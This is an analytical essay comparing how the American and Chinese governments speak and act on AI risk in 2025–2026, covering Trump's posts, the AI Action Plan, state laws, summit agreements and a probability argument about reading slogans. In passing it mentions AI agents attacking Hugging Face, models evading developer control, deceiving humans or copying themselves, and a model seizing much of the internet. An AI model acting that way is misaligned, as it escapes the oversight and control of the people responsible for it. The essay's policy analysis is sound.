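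Events since April fit a modest version of MIRI's reading. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI. In November, Trump said he and Xi would make "joint guardrails". Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw distrust as the main obstacle and warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". If they are right, the two governments could fail to agree on limits even if both want them.

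Matt Sheehan makes the narrower claim that the *Qiushi* essay has the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post that quotes him, cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", which would make the warning less dramatic. Neither point refutes Sheehan's claim, which is about what the Party will print. If the leadership adopted the wording, the phrase about human survival should appear in ministers' speeches or in the next Central Committee decision.

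Lee's September report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes a contest between control and speed. This contest explains why a minister, a spokesman and a Party journal sounded so different within ten weeks. But "control" has two meanings here, much as anquan does. Chen Yixin wants the Party to control what AI does to Chinese society, while Xue Lan wants people to keep control of AI itself. China could always put Chen's kind of control ahead of speed and still not address Xue's concern.

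The companies are already approaching the stage that Xue wants to avoid. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence, so they may not see where self-training could lead. The 2023 generative AI rules exempt research, so they don't require regulators to decide whether Zhipu or Xue is right until the model is released to the public.

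## American statements about winning the AI race, read by the same standard

American companies are also trying to build AI that can help design its successors. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei cited "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down in his September essay. Two days after the essay appeared, President Donald Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax.

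Many Western analysts would have taken Trump's post as proof of recklessness if a Chinese spokesman had written it. The post should be judged by the same standard as a slogan from Beijing, which means asking what authority it had, which danger Trump meant and what his government has done.

### Who speaks for the United States

An American president's executive order binds federal agencies, but it can't repeal a law. Congress makes laws for the whole country, each state makes its own, and courts can strike down both laws and executive orders. A president's social media post has no legal force, though officials the president can fire will take notice of it.

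| Date | Statement | Standing | Main danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Binds federal agencies | Rules that hold back American AI |
| February 2025 | Vice-President J. D. Vance's speech in Paris | Address to foreign governments | Excessive regulation |
| July 2025 | *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* | White House policy, mostly recommendations to agencies | Losing the race, but also weapons and cyberattacks |
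| December 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | Binds federal agencies | Differing rules in 50 states |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump's posts on AI risk | The president's own words, without legal force | A "conspiracy" that helps China |
| 10 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's speech in New York | Prepared remarks by a cabinet member | Serious AI incidents and misunderstandings with China |

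The January 2025 order, which Trump signed three days after taking office, made "global AI dominance" a policy goal and told agencies to undo any actions they had taken under President Biden's AI order that conflicted with it. Biden's order had required developers of the most capable models to give the government their safety test results. Ending that requirement is better evidence of risk tolerance than the phrase "global AI dominance" because it is an action.

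The same order called for an action plan within 180 days. According to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the White House asked how to enhance American "dominance" and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", and received more than 10,000 public comments. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out that the plan is not an executive order. The House Science Committee's hearing notice, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), shows that members of Congress were still considering in January 2026 which parts to support with legislation. The White House can't order California to carry out the plan the way the State Council can instruct a Chinese province to carry out AI+.

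American officials now also have something close to a tifa. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to a White House fact sheet, the two governments agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term. When Bessent talks about SI, he is using his president's name for advanced AI. A Chinese analyst who concluded from the term that the US Treasury expects superhuman machines would be making the kind of mistake that English readers make with anquan.

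### Which danger American officials mean

Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Many of his criticisms were about regulation, including European rules on technology companies and safety rules that he suspected large companies of requesting to keep out competitors. He also said that not every safety concern should be abandoned, but this qualification, like the one attached to Gong Ke's slogan, is much less well known.

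The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. These decisions are weak evidence of any of the three countries' tolerance for risk, because the declaration set no binding limits.

Trump was much more direct in September 2026. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. His view is close to "not developing is the greatest insecurity", since in both, falling behind is the real danger.

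But calling a danger a hoax is different from accepting it. If Trump believes what he wrote, his posts show that he perceives little risk. They don't show how much he would tolerate if he changed his mind. The worry is that new evidence might not change his mind, since he posted two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Other remarks by Trump fit poorly with the idea that there is nothing to fear. In the same posts, he said that a "STRONG AND SMART" president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* quotes his claim that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. A president who believed AI posed no danger would not need to boast about his power to control it. He may accept that companies can misuse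 AI but reject the idea that AI could escape human control.

Republican leaders backed Trump. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) summarises his and Vance's position as regulating smartly while staying ahead of China. Like the Chinese formula about development and security, this position combines two aims and leaves open which should take priority if they conflict.

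On 24 September, before talks with Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. A foreign reader without the context could easily take the words literally and think he wanted to freeze AI development, which is nearly the opposite of what he meant.

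President Trump has also inferred Chinese recklessness from Chinese policy himself. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports his claim that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Trump didn't say where Xi had announced it. Ten days later, Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

### Washington, the states and a banned model

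Some of the strictest American rules on frontier AI come from the states, and the federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1. The White House took a milder approach in the Action Plan. In the passage that CNAS (2025) reproduces, it wants to keep federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

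California's law on frontier AI took effect the following month. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Those risks include a model evading its developer's control, and the law also covers some dangers from models that a company uses only internally. China's 2023 generative AI rules exempt internal use, and no binding Chinese rule clearly covers loss of control.

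If the federal government struck down state AI safety laws and put nothing in their place, that would be fairly strong evidence that it tolerates risk or believes the danger is small. But a single national standard might be stricter than most state laws, so the attempt to override them is not enough to show either. Some states have added safety duties faster than Washington wanted, which is roughly the reverse of China, where provinces try to exceed the adoption target Beijing sets.

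Federal conduct has been mixed. In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a month later the Action Plan gave CAISI a leading part in testing frontier models for national security risks. The removal of "safety" from the name was therefore misleading on its own. In June 2026 Trump issued a fuller executive order on AI, and Matt Sheehan argued that it would not hurt American competition with China.

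The U.S. government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News. No Chinese equivalent is publicly known. The ban may be strong evidence against a charge of recklessness, but only if the government imposed it because of the model's dangerous abilities. It might also have had political motives, since the Pentagon had been trying to label Anthropic a security risk and the company's relations with the administration were poor.

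### Counting the safety items in two plans

The State Council's AI+ document and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* appeared within five weeks of each other in 2025. One way to compare them is to count how much of each is about safety. The AI+ document has 14 numbered points, and the Action Plan has 30 headings, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international policy.

The main rule here is to count a point or heading only if its chief subject is making AI systems safer, testing them, or preventing their use for mass harm. In the AI+ document, only point 14, on security, qualifies. Four of the Action Plan's headings do:

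- interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness, with a research programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA
- methods for evaluating AI systems
- government testing of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers
- biosecurity, including a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

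Two looser rules give different results. The first adds headings on cybersecurity, secure design, incident response and deepfakes in court. The second also adds anything mainly about AI law, including the State Council's point 13, which covers funding, law and the filing of models.

| What counts | AI+ document | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, testing and biosecurity | 1 of 14 (7%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
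| The same, plus cybersecurity, incidents and deepfakes | 1 of 14 (7%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| The same, plus law and regulation | 2 of 14 (14%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The American plan scores higher under every rule. But the ninth heading in the last row is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". A rule that counts the State Council's discussion of AI law must also count this heading, even though it calls for less regulation.

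The result also depends on the unit counted. The first six points of the AI+ document are divided into 17 smaller items, and counting those along with the other eight points gives one safety item in 25, or 4 percent. On the American side, AI Law Wiki puts the number of recommended actions at 90, of which about 15, or 17 percent, fall under the four safety headings.

No version of the count measures how much each government cares about safety. A heading may have a large budget behind it or none, and a count made in 2025 can't show which recommendations agencies later carried out. The two governments also put their safety policy in different kinds of documents. Counting pages on extreme risks in TC260's frameworks instead would put China far ahead, but would be an equally poor measure of concern for safety.

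The wording of the safety items is more informative. The State Council wants to prevent risks from "black-box" models, hallucinations and bias. The White House also says engineers can't explain a model's particular outputs, but its stated concern is that this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The White House names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as possible dangers, which the State Council does not. Neither document discusses AI that people can no longer correct or stop.

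### How the two countries' experts described extreme risks in 2024

Wasil and Durgin (2024) made a broader comparison in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collecting public statements by senior officials, academics and company leaders in both countries. For the Chinese side, they began by searching for 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and used the results to find further keywords, such as the terms for existential risk and alignment. They prioritized people in government or likely to advise it.

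Experts in both countries feared both losing control of AI and an intelligence explosion. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would by default be catastrophic. Don Beyer, a member of the US House of Representatives, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. The differences between the two countries were mostly institutional. Chinese standards dealt at length with content that violates socialist values, and the United States had an AI safety institute while China had none before CnAISDA.

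One Chinese quotation came from the requirements for generative AI, in which TC260 told providers to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. That was closer to a binding rule than anything else on the Chinese list, though TC260 left such risks out of its later draft standard.

The study is good evidence that experts in both countries had the same fears. It can't show how common those fears were, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out people who dismissed the risks. They call their method subjective and not comprehensive. Many of the people they quote were scientists or company heads with no power to decide policy.

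Applied to September 2026, that method would include Xi's remark about human control but not Trump's post calling the danger a hoax, so a reader of the list would not learn that the American president had rejected the warnings. Later comparisons have mostly been less systematic. The Business Times, for example, set the two leaders' remarks side by side and observed that they were jointly addressing warnings of a threat to humanity for the first time.

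### How similar the two governments are

Both governments treat falling behind as the chief danger. Trump, in the quotation that opens the Action Plan, calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a "national security imperative", and Chinese leaders describe development as the foundation of security. Both also regard rules as a burden on industry. The CAC softened its 2023 draft after Baidu and others objected, and the White House invited companies to complain about burdensome requirements before writing its plan.

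Officials in each country call the other's models a threat, as Chen Yixin did with Anthropic's Mythos. Bessent said in November 2026 that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The two governments differ more in their goals than in their fears. The White House describes a race against a rival, while the State Council names no competitor in the AI+ document and mainly wants existing AI used more widely. That difference could affect safety. A country can reach a 90 percent adoption rate with the models it already has and then stop, but to stay "unchallenged" it must keep improving its models for as long as anyone is close behind. Taken literally, the American goal gives a stronger reason than the Chinese one to build more capable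 models, although Chinese laboratories have ambitions of their own.

The United States also has far more computing power. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) cites estimates that China's domestic AI computing capacity is between 1 and 4 percent of America's. Chinese companies can use more than that by renting capacity abroad, but the gap is still large. Amodei fears a model that could take over large parts of the internet. As long as American companies lead, the first such model will probably be American.

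Two governments with the same tolerance for risk would therefore create different levels of risk. If both let companies train whatever they liked, the American decision would matter more at first, because American companies would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Drexel credits American companies with better safety work, which would reduce the difference, though Amodei and Altman evidently don't think it is enough. On the same weekend as Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

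The explanation of Chinese behaviour that most worries Drexel and Kelley is that people see a grave danger and continue anyway, and Altman's position resembles this. OpenAI and Anthropic kept building more capable models while their leaders warned about them. Both companies argue in their defence that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead, and both asked for help in slowing everyone down. Chinese officials who refuse to stop first could make the same argument.

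People can object to government policy much more freely in the United States than in China. Within days of Trump's posts, Democrats called on Congress to act, newspapers reported the dispute, and the heads of several leading AI companies publicly disagreed with him. California can regulate frontier AI against the president's wishes unless a court or Congress stops it. An American engineer who finds something alarming can go to the press with much less fear of arrest than a Chinese one.

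This makes it more likely that Americans will hear about a danger, but not that the government will stop it. Congress can be slow, companies can sue, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax can veto a bill. The Party leadership could order every Chinese laboratory to stop training a model and expect most to obey quickly, but that power is useful only if the leaders learn of the danger and believe it is real.

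The contrast is only partial. Trump's administration has shown it can punish an AI company it dislikes, which may make other companies less willing to speak. Chinese scientists such as Zeng Yi have used the Party's main newspaper to call for slower development.

### The incident channel and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their May summit in Beijing, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced dialogue channels uncertain. At the September summit in Washington, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits by November and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both sides confirmed this in their own statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

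The agreement did not limit what either country may build. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there had been "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

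Bessent gave the dialogue a more practical purpose in his speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, a ChinaTechNews report (2026), says he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help a cautious government without making it fall behind in the race. A risk-tolerant government would also give up very little by agreeing to them, so agreement reveals less about a government's risk tolerance than a promise to withhold a model that fails the tests.

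The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition. Nobody can check compliance with a limit on something the parties haven't defined, so "minimum guardrails" describes an intention at most.

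The most specific result, as Bessent described it, was that Trump and Xi agreed AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and elsewhere spoke only of "major" actions. A drone that chooses its own target might violate only the first version.

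Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

These events are weak evidence that either government is cautious, but they do count against the claim that both will refuse any restraint. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and eight weeks later he agreed in principle to some. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have wanted a successful summit. If the governments later agree on a test and on what happens to a model that fails it, it will look much more likely that he changed his mind.

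### The mirror argument

Anyone who thinks that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" shows China to be reckless should draw the same conclusion about the United States from "winning the race". Few people who call China reckless do. They also claim that China accepts dangers other countries would refuse, and statements that both governments make can't show that China is unusual.

The earlier example with invented probabilities shows how much this argument can establish. In that example, a risk-tolerant government uses a development slogan with probability 0.95, and a cautious government does so with probability 0.80. Assume that the same figures hold for the United States, that each government is equally likely to be tolerant or cautious, and that their attitudes are independent. Before either government's slogans are considered, the four possible combinations of attitudes are then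 equally likely.

| Possibility | At the start | After a Chinese slogan | After a similar American slogan as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments are risk-tolerant | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Only China is | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| Only the United States is | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| Both are cautious | 25% | 23% | 21% |

The American slogan about winning the AI race cancels out the weak evidence that China alone is risk-tolerant. It also makes it slightly more likely that both governments are risk-tolerant and slightly less likely that both are cautious. Citing the slogan is therefore a fair reply to the claim that China is worse, but it should not reassure anyone who is worried about AI.

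American slogans also have no bearing on the best evidence against China, which is its concealment of past disasters and its treatment of people who report bad news. Drexel and Kelley rely mainly on this evidence. To answer them with a similar comparison, someone would have to show that an American laboratory could hide a serious accident as easily as a Chinese one. That would be hard, because the United States has a free press and a state law that requires developers to report incidents.

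The American and Chinese governments differ in some of what they say and do about AI risk. Xi has said that AI must remain under human control, while Trump has called the fear of losing control a hoax, so the United States looks less careful on public statements alone. It looks more careful on conduct, because the American government has banned a frontier model at least temporarily and California has a binding law on catastrophic risk, whereas China's binding rules deal mainly with content and harm to users. A critic of either country can therefore build a case by citing only the statements or only the conduct.

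Their similar rhetoric could also make both countries less safe. Trump claimed that Xi would let nothing stand in AI's way in a post arguing against regulation in the United States. Chinese officials can cite Trump's words to argue against regulation in China. If each government takes the other's slogans as proof that the other will never slow down, both have a reason to hurry, even if both would have preferred to take more time.
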